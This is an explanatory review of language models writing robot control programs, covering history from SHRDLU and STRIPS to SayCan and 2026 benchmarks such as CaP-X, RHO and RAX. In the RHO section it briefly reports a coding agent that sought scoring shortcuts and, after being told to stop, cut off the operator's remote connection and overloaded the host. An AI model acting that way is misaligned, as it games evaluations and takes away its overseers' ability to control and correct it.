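# Robot control programs written by language models, and the skill libraries they build up

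## What does it mean for a language model to write a robot's control program?

A robot moves because software sends commands to its motors. For decades engineers wrote that software by hand, task by task. A large language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text and computer code to predict how a passage continues, and it can now write this software from a request in ordinary words. Someone types "put the mug on the shelf", the model produces a dozen lines of code, and the robot runs them. Since 2023 some of these systems have also saved the code and fixes that worked, to reuse in later tasks.

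A robot's *policy* is whatever maps its observations to its actions. The observations may be camera images, joint angles or force readings; the actions are movements of the arm and gripper. In the systems that Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) review in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, the policy is usually a neural network, but a program that takes in a camera image and sends out arm movements is also a policy. When a language model writes the program, the approach is called *code-as-policy*, after *Code as Policies* by Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022).

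A control program written by a language model usually calls *primitives*, ready-made functions such as "find the mug" or "close the gripper", rather than commanding the motors directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that act in the physical world, sorts primitives into perception, planning and control, and adds a newer kind, the trained neural policy, which the program can call like any other function.

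### A program for one mug

The program below is an illustration. Its three main functions are based on the tools that *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model controlling a real two-armed robot. Distances are in metres, and `above(x, h)` means the point `h` metres above `x`.

```
 1  shelf = localize_object("shelf")
 2  handle = localize_object("mug handle")
 3  set_gripper(1.0)
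 4  move_to_pose(above(handle, 0.10))
 5  move_to_pose(handle)
 6  set_gripper(0.0)
 7  if gripper_opening() < 0.05:
 8      raise RuntimeError("missed the mug")
 9  move_to_pose(above(handle, 0.30))
10  move_to_pose(above(shelf, 0.15))
11  move_to_pose(above(shelf, 0.05))
12  set_gripper(1.0)
```

Lines 1 and 2 need a camera that measures depth as well as colour. The function finds the pixels that match the words, works out how far away they are, and converts this into a *pose*, a position and orientation in the robot's coordinates. The conversion is correct only if the robot's record of the camera's position is correct. Line 3 opens the gripper, whose setting ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (open).

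Lines 4 and 5 move the hand to a point ten centimetres above the handle and then down around it. For each call, other software must find joint angles that put the hand at the target and a path there that avoids collisions. Line 6 closes the fingers. Line 7 makes the program's only decision, by checking whether the fingers have closed almost completely, which means they are holding nothing. If so, line 8 stops the run before the arm carries an empty hand to the shelf. Otherwise the arm lifts the mug, moves it over the shelf, lowers it and lets go.

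Line 11 sets the mug down correctly only if the hand grips the handle five centimetres above the mug's base, so that the base just touches the board when the hand is five centimetres above the board. The program doesn't check this because it never measures the mug. With a taller mug, the same line would push it into the wood.

The language model finishes its work before line 1 runs. The test in line 7 uses the gripper's sensor and does not call the model again. A language model can also direct a robot one call at a time, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last, but Li and colleagues do not count that as a program. Directing a robot this way leaves a transcript of past choices, whereas a program specifies in advance when to branch and what to repeat, so someone can run it again.

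### What surrounds the program

A language model only produces text. The software around it, the *harness*, supplies the request and the list of primitives, runs the code, records the outcome and decides what to keep. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) treats the models and the harness together as the robot's task-execution system, which is sensible because a change to either can change what the arm does.

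Suppose an earlier draft of line 2 had looked for "mug" instead of "mug handle". The function would return the middle of the mug, the hand would come down there, and the fingers would fail to grip it. To find the fault, a person or a model needs the *execution trace*, the record of the run. For every call to a primitive, ASPIRE's trace stores the function's name, its inputs and outputs, whether it reported an error, and images from just before and just after, but not the full video. Here the trace would contain a target in the wrong place, which points to a fault in line 2 rather than in the gripper.

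Most of this trial and error happens in a *simulator*, software that computes how objects would move and collide. A *seed* is a number that sets the starting conditions of a simulated run, such as where the mug stands and what clutter surrounds it. A program that works on one seed may work only for that arrangement, so researchers reserve some seeds for testing. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with altered layouts and goals, Lu and colleagues let the system debug its program for each task on 15 seeds and then measured success on 50 others.

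Someone or something must also decide whether a run succeeded, because the program can reach line 12 without the robot having done the task. Lu and colleagues, describing their real-robot tools, note that a completed movement confirms only the movement. The mug may have slipped out halfway. Whatever makes the decision is the *judge*. It can be a check of the simulator's internal state, a person, or a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and answers in words. Different judges can miss different things. For example, a check that compares the mug's coordinates with the shelf's would pass a mug lying on its side, unless it also tested the mug's orientation.

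### The same task without a program

The main alternative is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. It usually starts as a vision-language model. People steer robots through many tasks by remote control, and these demonstrations are recorded. Training then adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, until it reproduces what the person did in each recorded situation. On the mug task, it would take in the current images and the words "put the mug on the shelf", output a short sequence of arm movements, and repeat with new images until the mug was in place.

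No line of code in this process specifies where the mug is or how high to lift it. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has seven billion weights, and nobody can identify the ones that represent the height of the shelf. A trained network can still be changed. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including further training on new data and adding a small second network that corrects the first one's movements. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* when they conclude that nobody can edit, audit or recombine what a VLA has learned once training ends. But a VLA does not allow local edits. With a written program, an engineer who wants the mug released two centimetres higher changes one number in line 11 and can foresee the effect. With a VLA, she has to collect examples of higher releases, train the network again, and check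 that it has not lost other tasks, a known hazard called forgetting.

The mug program is stored as a few hundred characters of text, so a harness can keep ten versions of it and compare them. A VLA, by contrast, has no separate file for handling mugs, because that ability is stored in the same weights as its ability to handle drawers.

The program can still be the worse policy, because it handles only the problems its writer anticipated. Line 7 covers one of these, but no line covers a mug that slips after line 9, so the program would lower an empty hand to the shelf and open it. A VLA with enough practice may respond to a slip that no one described. The program is also limited to its primitives. If no function reports force, no line can react to it. The two approaches are easy to combine. For example, one call to a VLA with the instruction "pick up the mug" could replace lines 3 to 6. An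 engineer could still follow the rest of the program's logic, but not what happens inside that call.

### Where experience can persist

If line 8 fires and the harness tries again, the robot may do better the second time without having learned anything lasting. To test for lasting learning, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) suggests resetting the context, the surroundings and the task, starting an independent attempt, and checking what carries over.

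A robot system can store what it learns from experience in three places. The first is the model's weights, since training on recordings of successful mug runs changes them and so changes how the model behaves. The second is stored code, such as a function `pick_by_handle(name)` taken from lines 2 to 8. The third is stored text, such as a note that mugs are easier to hold by the handle. Stored code can run as it is, but stored text has no effect until a language model reads it and writes a program that follows it.

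Both reviews of self-improving robots use finer divisions. Luo and colleagues separate policies, world models (networks that predict what an action will lead to), external knowledge such as memories and programs, and the learning procedure itself. Han and colleagues separate policies, world models, memory and skills, and programs with their harnesses. Both lists sort changes by function, which helps identify what improved. The medium matters more for determining what someone can open, correct or delete, and nearly everything on either list is weights, code or text.

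Repairs are worth keeping because, as Lu and colleagues observe, an agent in a system that discards them has no more experience on its hundredth task than on its first. But a stored program also runs in situations it was not written for. If line 11 is stored and reused, a number that was correct for one mug is applied to every mug, without the language model that chose it checking it again.

Li and colleagues report results from SEAR, a benchmark in which coding agents practice on 330 simulated robot tasks. A program developed on a standard set of manipulation tasks succeeded from 94.4% of the held-out starting states. When the scene camera moved, success fell to 9%, because the program assumed a camera position and never checked it. Lines 1 and 2 of the mug program could fail in the same way. A VLA trained on the runs of such programs still succeeded 69% of the time after the camera moved.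 This result covers only one kind of change, in simulation, and does not establish which approach is better overall. On another group of tasks in the same benchmark, the VLA reached 61.0% and code reached 97.1%.

Stored code can fail even if the robot's surroundings stay the same. Han and colleagues point out that a new tool interface can invalidate an older skill. Suppose an update to the robot's software makes `set_gripper` take its value in millimetres. Line 3 would then open the fingers by one millimetre, even though its code hasn't changed.

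### What counts as a skill

A *skill* is a piece of code or written guidance, drawn from experience and stored for reuse on later tasks. A *skill library* is the collection of skills that a system keeps from one task to the next. Li and colleagues add that a skill usually has to pass a test before it enters the library. The definition here omits the test because some systems skip it. For example, one system in their survey builds its skills directly from successful runs, with no separate check.

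The repair to line 2 could become a skill that reads: "If the fingers miss a cup, jug or pot, locate the handle instead of the whole object and grip there." This skill includes a sign of failure, a condition for use and a remedy. Entries in ASPIRE's library have the same form, with a sketch of code where one helps. Lu and colleagues found that a task program is rarely worth reusing in full.

A program written for one task counts as a skill only if the harness stores it and a later task uses it. The twelve lines that put the mug on the shelf would be a skill if reused, though a narrow one. Some systems store whole programs for reuse.

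A primitive differs from a learned skill in its origin. Engineers supplied `set_gripper` before the robot had attempted anything, so Jena and colleagues do not count a fixed set of functions as memory. Skills and primitives can be hard to tell apart in use, because a program calls `pick_by_handle("kettle")` exactly as it calls a primitive. Only the function's history shows that it came out of a failed attempt to lift a mug.

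A log of past runs becomes a skill when a person or a model draws from it a procedure or a piece of advice that applies beyond the run it came from. Five hundred traces of mugs lifted and dropped record what happened, but they contain no instructions for the next attempt. A harness may still search old logs for a similar case, and Jena and colleagues count a retrievable text record of past solutions as memory.

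The word "skill" has other uses in robotics. Jena and colleagues list five, including a behaviour inside a trained network and a motion package that a customer downloads from a manufacturer's store for the robot to replay. Their "code" sense, an executable program built on a set of functions, is closest to the definition used here, but it leaves out written guidance. They describe ASPIRE's library as validated code, although most of it is written advice. The difference matters because a stored function behaves the same whichever language model calls it, while two models given the same written advice may write different programs.

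## How did robots get from parsing commands to running generated programs?

Two projects from around 1970 anticipated much of today's code-as-policy work. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English commands by running small procedures. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), software for a mobile robot named Shakey planned the robot's actions and saved the plans for later tasks. Both systems could use only the words or actions that people had written out in advance, and much of the later work was an attempt to reduce that dependence.

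### Commands in a toy world

SHRDLU controlled a simulated arm that moved a few toy blocks on a screen. When someone typed "pick up a big red block", the arm moved a green block off the red one and then lifted the red one. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) expressed the system's knowledge as programs instead of tables of rules. The definition of the word "one", for example, was a procedure that searched earlier sentences for what it could stand for. The grammar could call such procedures and a reasoning program before it had finished parsing a sentence. That helped with commands like "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", which can mean two things. SHRDLU checked both readings against the scene and carried out the one that fitted.

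Users could also add to SHRDLU's abilities. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) gives a sample dialogue in which the user defines a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then types "build one". SHRDLU had no routine for building steeples, so it derived a plan from the definition, cleared one of the green cubes and stacked the pieces.

SHRDLU depended on its world being very small. It had a vocabulary of about 200 words, and its data gave the position of every block, so it never had to find one with a camera. Winograd kept the subject tiny on purpose, to study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together, and did not write the program for use with a real robot.

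### Shakey's stored plans

Shakey worked in real rooms, in a project that ran from 1966 to 1972, according to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*. The robot was a vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. It, too, accepted typed English commands. Raphael, Duda and colleagues planned one experiment with it in *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, SRI's report for 1970–71. A language program turned a command to block a door with a box into a single logical formula, and a planner called STRIPS then looked for actions that would make the formula true.

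Engineers had programmed each physical action, such as going through a door. For STRIPS they described it in three parts: what must hold before the action, which facts it makes true and which it makes false. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, illustrate the search with a robot in room R1 that has to fetch a box from room R2. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. Pushing the box through door D1 would put it in R1, but to push it the robot must be in R2, and going through D1 would put it there. The plan therefore has two steps:

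```
GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)
```

Such a plan is of little use unless the robot often finds the same box in the same room. Fikes and colleagues wanted to store a general version, which they called a MACROP, short for "macro operator". Replacing every name with a variable does not work, because some names have to stay. For example, if the second step were a special push that works only from R2 to R1, the robot would have to enter R2. Replacing each name with a variable also leaves the plan less general than it could be. The robot would have to bring the box back to the room where the robot started, which neither action requires.

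Their procedure begins with a version that is too general and then tightens it. It takes the facts about the starting situation on which the plan relied and gives every occurrence of a name a variable of its own, even where the same name occurs twice. It leaves the arguments of both actions open. Then it repeats the logical proofs by which STRIPS had shown that each action was possible, and wherever a proof needs two variables to stand for the same thing, it merges them. To push a box the robot must be in the same room as the box, so the room the robot enters and the room that holds the box become one variable, `r2`. No proof ties the starting room to the final one, and they stay separate:

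```
GOTHRU(d1, r1, r2)
PUSHTHRU(b, d2, r2, r3)
```

The plan now covers going into a neighbouring room and pushing a box from there into any room that adjoins it.

Generalising in this way can introduce errors. If a plan pushes one box to one place and a second box to another, and variables replace the names, STRIPS could fill in the same box twice and infer that it ended up in two places at once. Fikes and colleagues prevented this by making the first result conditional on the two boxes being different. The mug program in the previous section has the opposite fault, because its five centimetres stayed a constant when it should have been a variable.

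The software stored each MACROP as a *triangle table*, which lists the facts that each step adds and marks the ones that later steps rely on. STRIPS could use this table to extract only the part of a plan it needed. In one worked example, it cut a seven-step plan down to the three steps that produce two particular facts. A program called PLANEX also used the table to guide execution. After each action, it looked for the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps would still reach the goal, so it could skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. In one run, Shakey found a box blocking the door to its target room, and PLANEX filled in the plan's variables differently to send the robot through another room. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) later proposed an expanded version of the format as a general robot programming language.

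Fikes and colleagues tested how much stored plans helped STRIPS on a sequence of five problems. Total time fell from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds on the second problem and from 14 minutes 9 seconds to 4 minutes 37 seconds on the fourth, but only from 7 minutes 3 seconds to 6 minutes 34 seconds on the third. The fifth problem needed eleven steps, and STRIPS could not solve it without stored plans. The software also deleted any stored plan (MACROP) that a longer one wholly contained. Fikes and colleagues warned that a system that keeps learning plans must also discard some.

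The stored MACROPs were almost a skill library in the sense used here, except that each came from a proof made before the robot had moved. If an engineer had described an action wrongly, the proof would still succeed, but the plan would fail when the robot carried it out. Fikes and colleagues suggested that a robot should correct its description of an action that keeps failing to have the listed effect, but they offered no method for doing so. The timings also measure planning rather than physical success, as two of the five problems involve opening a door, which Shakey had no routine for.

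### Learning what words refer to

Winograd wrote SHRDLU's word meanings by hand. Researchers later built systems that learned from examples how to connect words to the physical world, a problem known as *grounding*.

Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, worked on commands for a robotic forklift, such as "put the pallet on the truck". There may be several pallets in view and many places to set one down. An interpretation of the command assigns an object, a place or an action to each phrase, and the system has to score how well an interpretation fits. Learning a separate score for each whole sentence would require examples of every sentence, so Tellex and colleagues split the score along the sentence's grammatical structure:

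```
score = P("the pallet" matches object A)
      × P("the truck" matches object B)
      × P("on" matches place C, relative to B)
      × P("put" matches action D, applied to A and C)
```

Each factor is the estimated probability that a phrase matches what the interpretation assigns to it, and the system searches for the interpretation with the highest product. If a spot on the bed of the truck scores 0.9 for "on" and a spot beside it scores 0.1, then with all other factors equal, the interpretation using the spot on the bed scores nine times as high. What the system learns about "on" from one command applies to every other command that contains the word. The training commands came from people who watched videos of a forklift at work and wrote what they would have told its operator.

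The result is a choice of objects, places and movements for the scene at hand. It can't express an instruction such as "keep going until you reach a junction, and if the door is closed, turn back". To handle such instructions, Matuszek, Herbst and colleagues trained a parser to translate route directions into a small robot control language with loops and conditions (*Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands to a Robot Control System*, 2012).

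Their training data consisted of English commands, each paired with its translation. The system learns a probabilistic grammar from these pairs. Each word or phrase has one or more entries, each combining a grammatical category with a fragment of control code. Rules join neighbouring fragments into larger ones, and learned weights favour the combinations that reproduce the translations in the training data. For instance, "Go to the next junction" can become a loop that moves the robot forward until it is at a junction. The robot checks for the junction as it moves, so it can follow directions through a building it has no map of.

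This was already a program generated from ordinary language. But a person had to translate every training example, and a grammar trained on corridors and junctions has no entries for mugs or drawers.

### Choosing from a menu

A large language model needs no such grammar, because its training text includes what people have written about mugs, drawers and spills. But it has no information about the particular robot, so it may respond to "I spilled my drink, can you help?" by proposing a vacuum cleaner to a robot that has none. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) presents SayCan, a system in which the model can choose only from a fixed list of short behaviours, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". The paper calls these behaviours skills, but this report calls them primitives.

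At each step SayCan gives every behaviour on the list a score. The language model supplies the probability of the behaviour's description as the next step in answering the instruction; it writes nothing itself and only rates the wording on the list. A *value function*, a network trained in simulation by trial and error with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimates from the robot's current observation how likely the behaviour is to succeed. For an instruction *i*, a current state *s* and a behaviour with description *d*, SayCan multiplies the two:

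```
P(progress | i, s, d)  ∝  P(d is useful | i) × P(d succeeds | s)
```

The formula assumes that a behaviour that fails contributes nothing. Suppose that someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. With invented numbers, three entries on the list might score as follows:

| Behaviour | Useful for the instruction | Succeeds from here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
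| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| "go to the table" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge", and the gripper would close on air. The product is highest for "find a sponge", so SayCan runs that behaviour, adds its description to the text and scores the whole list again. With a sponge now in front of the robot, "pick up the sponge" might have the highest score, at 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. SayCan repeats the process until "done" scores highest.

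Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock office kitchen, and human raters judged the results. SayCan chose a correct sequence for 84% of the instructions, and the robot carried out 74% successfully. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%. When the researchers removed the success estimates, correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The largest drop, from 64% to 18%, was on instructions whose right answer depended on the robot's current situation, such as whether it already held the object. Replacing Google's PaLM with an older language model, FLAN, lowered successful execution from 74% to 61%, although the robot's behaviours were the same.

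Engineers could extend the robot's list of behaviours by supplying a new behaviour, its value function and an example for the language model to follow. When they added behaviours for using drawers, SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

### Telling the model what happened

SayCan's language model gets no feedback on how a step went. If the robot drops the sponge, the text still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step. The value functions respond to the new camera image, but they give the model no signal that it needs a different plan.

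*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives the model the missing information as text. After each step, a success detector adds a line stating whether the behaviour worked. Other lines can list the objects in view, and the model can ask questions, which a person answered in these experiments. The model chooses its next step based on the whole transcript. In one demonstration, the researchers made a purple block too heavy for the arm to lift. After the failed attempt and a typed hint about the weight, the model proposed finding a lighter block and completed the task.

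Over 120 kitchen trials, including some in which people deliberately made the robot's behaviours fail, SayCan succeeded 30.8% of the time. Adding reports of success and failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding object descriptions raised it to 60.4%. The reports mattered most when something went wrong. On drawer tasks with deliberate interference, SayCan never succeeded, while the version with feedback succeeded in 44.4% of trials. People supplied the object descriptions in the kitchen, so the 60.4% does not show what the robot could have achieved with its own perception. In a smaller tabletop experiment, an automatic object detector supplied both kinds of feedback, and success still rose from 20% to 90%, though averaged over only ten runs.

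Feedback helps only when it is correct. A false report of failure causes an unnecessary retry, and a false report of success hides the failure from the model. Huang and colleagues also saw the model ignore correct feedback and propose steps with objects that were not there. The method does not carry the transcript over to the next task.

### The limit of the menu

Ahn and colleagues name the range and quality of the available behaviours as SayCan's main bottleneck. Huang and colleagues make the same point about their own system, where the robot can do only what its low-level behaviours allow, however well the language model reasons. The language model also could not adjust those behaviours. "Put the mug ten centimetres to the left of the plate" would need an entry on the list for that object, direction and distance, and twelve centimetres would need another. Matuszek and colleagues' control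 language could express a procedure that nobody had listed, but only in a domain for which someone had written training translations.

Stronger models no longer always need a menu of actions to choose a robot's steps one at a time. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can generate movement commands for a robot's hand from camera images without training for the task. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best specially trained policy in the comparison. In 2022 no model could do this. Two systems from that year, Code as Policies and ProgPrompt, avoided the menu by having a general language model write a program, guided by a few examples in its instructions instead of a trained grammar. Such a program can specify a distance like ten centimetres as a number in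 a line of code.

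## How does code-as-policies work, and how well do such programs perform?

Code as Policies relies on a language model's ability to continue a text. Liang and colleagues used Codex, a variant of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on computer code, and gave it a *prompt* (the text to continue) in three parts. The first lines import the functions that the robot offers. Next come sample commands, each followed by code that carries it out. The commands are comments, lines that begin with # and have no effect when the program runs. The last line is the new command. Here is a prompt in that format, with a mug and a plate in place of the coloured blocks and bowls of the original experiments:

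```
from robot import get_pos, put_first_on_second

# move the bowl to the right.
target = get_pos("bowl") + [0.30, 0]
put_first_on_second("bowl", target)

# put the mug ten centimetres to the left of the plate.
```

Codex would then write the missing code:

```
target = get_pos("plate") + [-0.10, 0]
put_first_on_second("mug", target)
```

The function `get_pos` runs an object detector and returns an object's position on the table in metres. The function `put_first_on_second` is a routine written by an engineer that picks up one object and places it at a target. The program calculates the target, so the request doesn't need its own predefined skill. Codex could also turn vague words into numbers. When told to move a block "a bit" to the right, it chose ten centimetres.

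### Loops and functions that do not exist yet

Codex could use constructions that were missing from the examples, because its training data was full of them. The tabletop prompt contained no `while` loop, yet the model wrote one when a command called for repetition. "Move the mug right, five centimetres at a time, until it is past the plate" could become:

```
while get_pos("mug")[0] < get_pos("plate")[0]:
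    put_first_on_second("mug", get_pos("mug") + [0.05, 0])
```

The program detects the mug again on each pass through the loop, so it responds to where the mug ended up. The feedback is slow because each pass is a complete pick-and-place and the loop cannot correct a movement already under way.

The model may also call a function that nobody has written. Suppose its program for "stack the dishes" contains the line `stack_in_order(["plate", "bowl", "mug"])`. Before running the program, the software around the model looks for functions that it calls but that do not exist. It sends each missing name back to Codex with a different prompt, which asks only for a definition:

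```
def stack_in_order(names):
    for below, above in zip(names, names[1:]):
        put_first_on_second(above, below)
```

If a function that Codex writes calls another undefined function, the software has Codex define that one too, repeating until every function is defined. Codex infers what a function should do mostly from its name and the way the program uses it, so a misleading name can produce a function that runs without error but does the wrong thing.

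The software also checked the code before running it and rejected any that imported other software or ran text as code. This check protected the computer but did not cover where the arm would go.

### What the 2022 programs could do

Liang and colleagues compared their programs with CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, on simulated tasks with blocks and bowls. On familiar tasks with several steps, the programs succeeded 97% of the time and CLIPort 79%. On familiar tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. When both the instructions and the details in them were new, CLIPort's success rate fell to about zero on both kinds of task, while the programs succeeded 80% of the time on tasks with several steps and 62% on tasks that needed geometry. Real robots also drew shapes, sorted toys and fetched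 things in a kitchen, but Liang and colleagues gave no success rates for these tasks.

Having the model write missing functions helped mainly when the model was large. On 37 robot-programming problems, it raised the larger Codex model's score from 81% to 95%, but a small GPT-3 model's score only from 3% to 5%.

Liang and colleagues already described the idea of a skill library in the paper, writing that generated programs could "accumulate their own libraries over time", with new programs calling functions that earlier ones had defined. However, they reported no comparison of success rates between robots with and without such a library, and they did not propose a test for deciding which functions to keep.

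*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) used a similar prompt, but added a list of the objects in the room and sample programs that check conditions before acting. For instance, a program for heating salmon checks that the microwave is open and opens it if not. A language model judges each condition from a text description of the scene. On ten tasks in a simulated household, GPT-3 succeeded 34% of the time when the sample programs included these checks and explanatory comments, 18% when they included neither, and never when the prompt was in ordinary English instead of code. On a real robot arm, the programs had no checks and only one primitive, which put one object in or on another.

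### Running, reading and rewriting

Both systems wrote a plan once and ran it. In 2026 the program is usually written by a *coding agent*, a language model that can run code, read the result and edit the code, often many times. Programmers already used such agents for ordinary software, and Li and colleagues say they came to robotics in 2026.

In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a language model rewrites the robot's entire controller between attempts. The controller runs on its own during each attempt. Afterwards, the model receives a few images, a log of the stages the controller went through, and measurements such as the smallest distance between hand and object, then writes a new version. The model can thus trace a failure to a particular line, such as a wrong sign in the formula that converts image positions into positions in space. Without demonstrations, the method reached 100%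 success on two simulated tasks and 91% on a third, stacking cubes. In the remaining failures, the gripper touched the target cube. The model identified this cause but never found a way to place the cube without that contact.

### How much of the work the primitives do

A function such as `put_first_on_second` contains an engineer's solution to the grasp, the path and the release. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the success of robot control programs written by language models depends on such functions. Its environment, CaP-Gym, contains 187 simulated tasks from three existing collections. Its benchmark, CaP-Bench, uses seven of these, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to the other, with 100 trials per task at each setting. The study tested 12 language models, among them Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison,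 seven of the researchers wrote and debugged their own programs with the same functions, and their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials.

Each model first had to write a program in one attempt, with four levels of help:

| Level | Object positions come from | Functions available | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | the simulator, exactly | high-level, made by engineers | no |
| S2 | camera images | high-level, made by engineers | no |
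| S3 | camera images | low-level parts | yes |
| S4 | camera images | low-level parts | no |

One low-level part finds the pixels that match a phrase, and another computes the joint angles that put the robot's hand at a given position. Average success fell at every step from S1 to S4, and at S4 no model matched the human-written programs. Crashes caused only part of the fall, since other programs ran to the end and still failed at the task.

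High-level functions also restrict what a program can do. A program built from lower-level functions can switch to a second way of detecting an object when the first fails, but a high-level function can do this only if its author planned for it.

Most models improved when they could read their program's output and error messages and then continue. Raw camera images made the results worse, but text descriptions of what had changed in the scene, written by a separate vision-language model, improved them. With these descriptions and several turns, Gemini 3 Pro did about as well with low-level parts as with high-level functions. The finding about images may already be out of date, since all 12 models came out in 2025 or earlier and GPT-6 Astra can now steer a robot arm from camera images.

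Fu and colleagues combined the techniques that had worked into a system called CaP-Agent0. It uses low-level functions over several turns, reads the scene descriptions, and at each turn merges nine candidate programs into one. It also has nine helper functions extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 equalled or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, although the helper functions came from runs on those same tasks. On two tasks from a household simulator that was not a source of the helper functions, it picked up a radio in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for the human-written programs, and a soda can in 72%, the same rate as theirs.

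The environment can also train the model that writes the programs. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Fu and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, and then tested it in simulation and on a real arm:

| Task | Before training | After training | Human program |
|---|---|---|---|
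| Lift a cube, simulated | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe a spill, simulated | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real | 12% | 76% | 84% |

In this case the robot's experience is stored in the model's weights rather than in a library. *CaPtain* (2026) trains a small vision-language model in a similar way, first on synthetic examples and then with reinforcement learning.

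### Searching for the program in advance

CaP-Agent0 may call language models 66 times during one trial while the robot waits. Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) note in *RHO* that CaP-Agent0's success rate on the seven tasks drops from 68.3% to 24% if it has only one turn and no scene descriptions. Their own method rewrites the code before the robot starts the task.

RHO, short for Robotics Harness Optimization, searches over whole folders of program files. In each round, a coding agent takes a version from a pool, runs it in the simulator, reads the errors and edits as many files as it needs. The software scores the old and new versions on the same few practice trials, with credit for partial progress, and accepts the new one only if its total is higher. A version can stay in the pool if it has the best score so far on even one validation trial, because a program that is poor overall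 may contain the only working method for a difficult task. When the search ends, the version with the highest average on the validation trials becomes the robot's program, and no model edits it after that.

| Successes in 100 trials | CaP-Agent0, several turns | RHO, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 97 | 98 |
| Stack cubes | 98 | 98 |
| Re-stack cubes | 89 | 54 |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 0 | 1 |
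| Wipe a spill | 100 | 100 |
| Lift with two arms | 74 | 53 |
| Pass between arms | 20 | 86 |
| Overall | 68.3% | 70.0% |

The overall scores are nearly equal, but RHO's advantage comes entirely from passing objects between arms, and it does much worse at two other tasks. Its main benefit is that no more code has to be written once the program is finished. The search took 200 rounds and $2,821 in model fees. The same model, GPT-5.5, reached only 30% in a single round with no limit on its steps, so much of the result comes from repeated selection.

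A search like this can fit the practice cases too closely. In *Scale and Selection* (2026), an agent that revised a robot's harness using ten practice runs reached 70% on its training set and 54% on held-out cases. RHO practised on ten of the 100 trials for each task, so 90% of its test trials were new. The coding agents also looked for shortcuts. In one early run, an agent that had been told to stop writing answers for individual trials cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the host computer. Elmaaroufi and colleagues then separated the agents from the scoring software instead of relying on instructions.

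RHO's experiments were all in simulation. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) shows how badly a program developed in simulation can perform on a real robot. An agent refined a program for plugging in a charger over ten rounds of simulation, but on the real robot the program failed in all 30 trials, each time before the arm had picked up the plug. The simulated images were cleaner than real ones, and the simulated depth sensor lacked the real one's blind regions at close range. The program interpreted images and depth with code developed on this simulated data. Fu and colleagues' trained model avoided the problem because it left perception to ready-made functions. When the agent could switch freely between real trials and simulation, its program succeeded in all 30 trials. Each figure comes from a single development run, so chance may account for some of the difference.

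With that mixed method, finished programs for eight real tasks succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%), with no language model or person involved during execution. Average times ranged from about 1 to 2.3 minutes. During development, however, people reset the scene up to ten times per task and, when the agent asked, guided the robot's arms through the movement.

### Programs against trained networks

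Programs measure the scene afresh and follow explicit logic, so a new layout should affect them less than it affects a network trained on demonstrations. The first results in 2026 only partly supported this. On LIBERO-Pro, Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5, a leading VLA. When the instruction named a different object from the one in training, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in about 16% of trials and π0.5 in fewer than 1%. When objects had swapped places, π0.5 did slightly better, succeeding in 25% of trials compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0. RHO later averaged 45.0% over both kinds of change, compared with 18.2% for CaP-Agent0 and 12.8% for π0.5.

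The largest differences so far come from RAX, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*. Its coding agent has no hand-made action primitives. The agent practises a task for a fixed number of episodes and writes a program, which then runs alone on unseen layouts. The comparison includes VLAs and *world-action models*, related networks that also learn to predict how the scene will change.

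| Simulated benchmark | RAX programs | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, original layouts | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO-Pro, objects swapped | 76.0% | 42.3% |
| RoboDojo, seven tasks (partial credit) | 78.3% | 24.9% |
| DexJoCo, hands with fingers | 96.7% | 65.3% |
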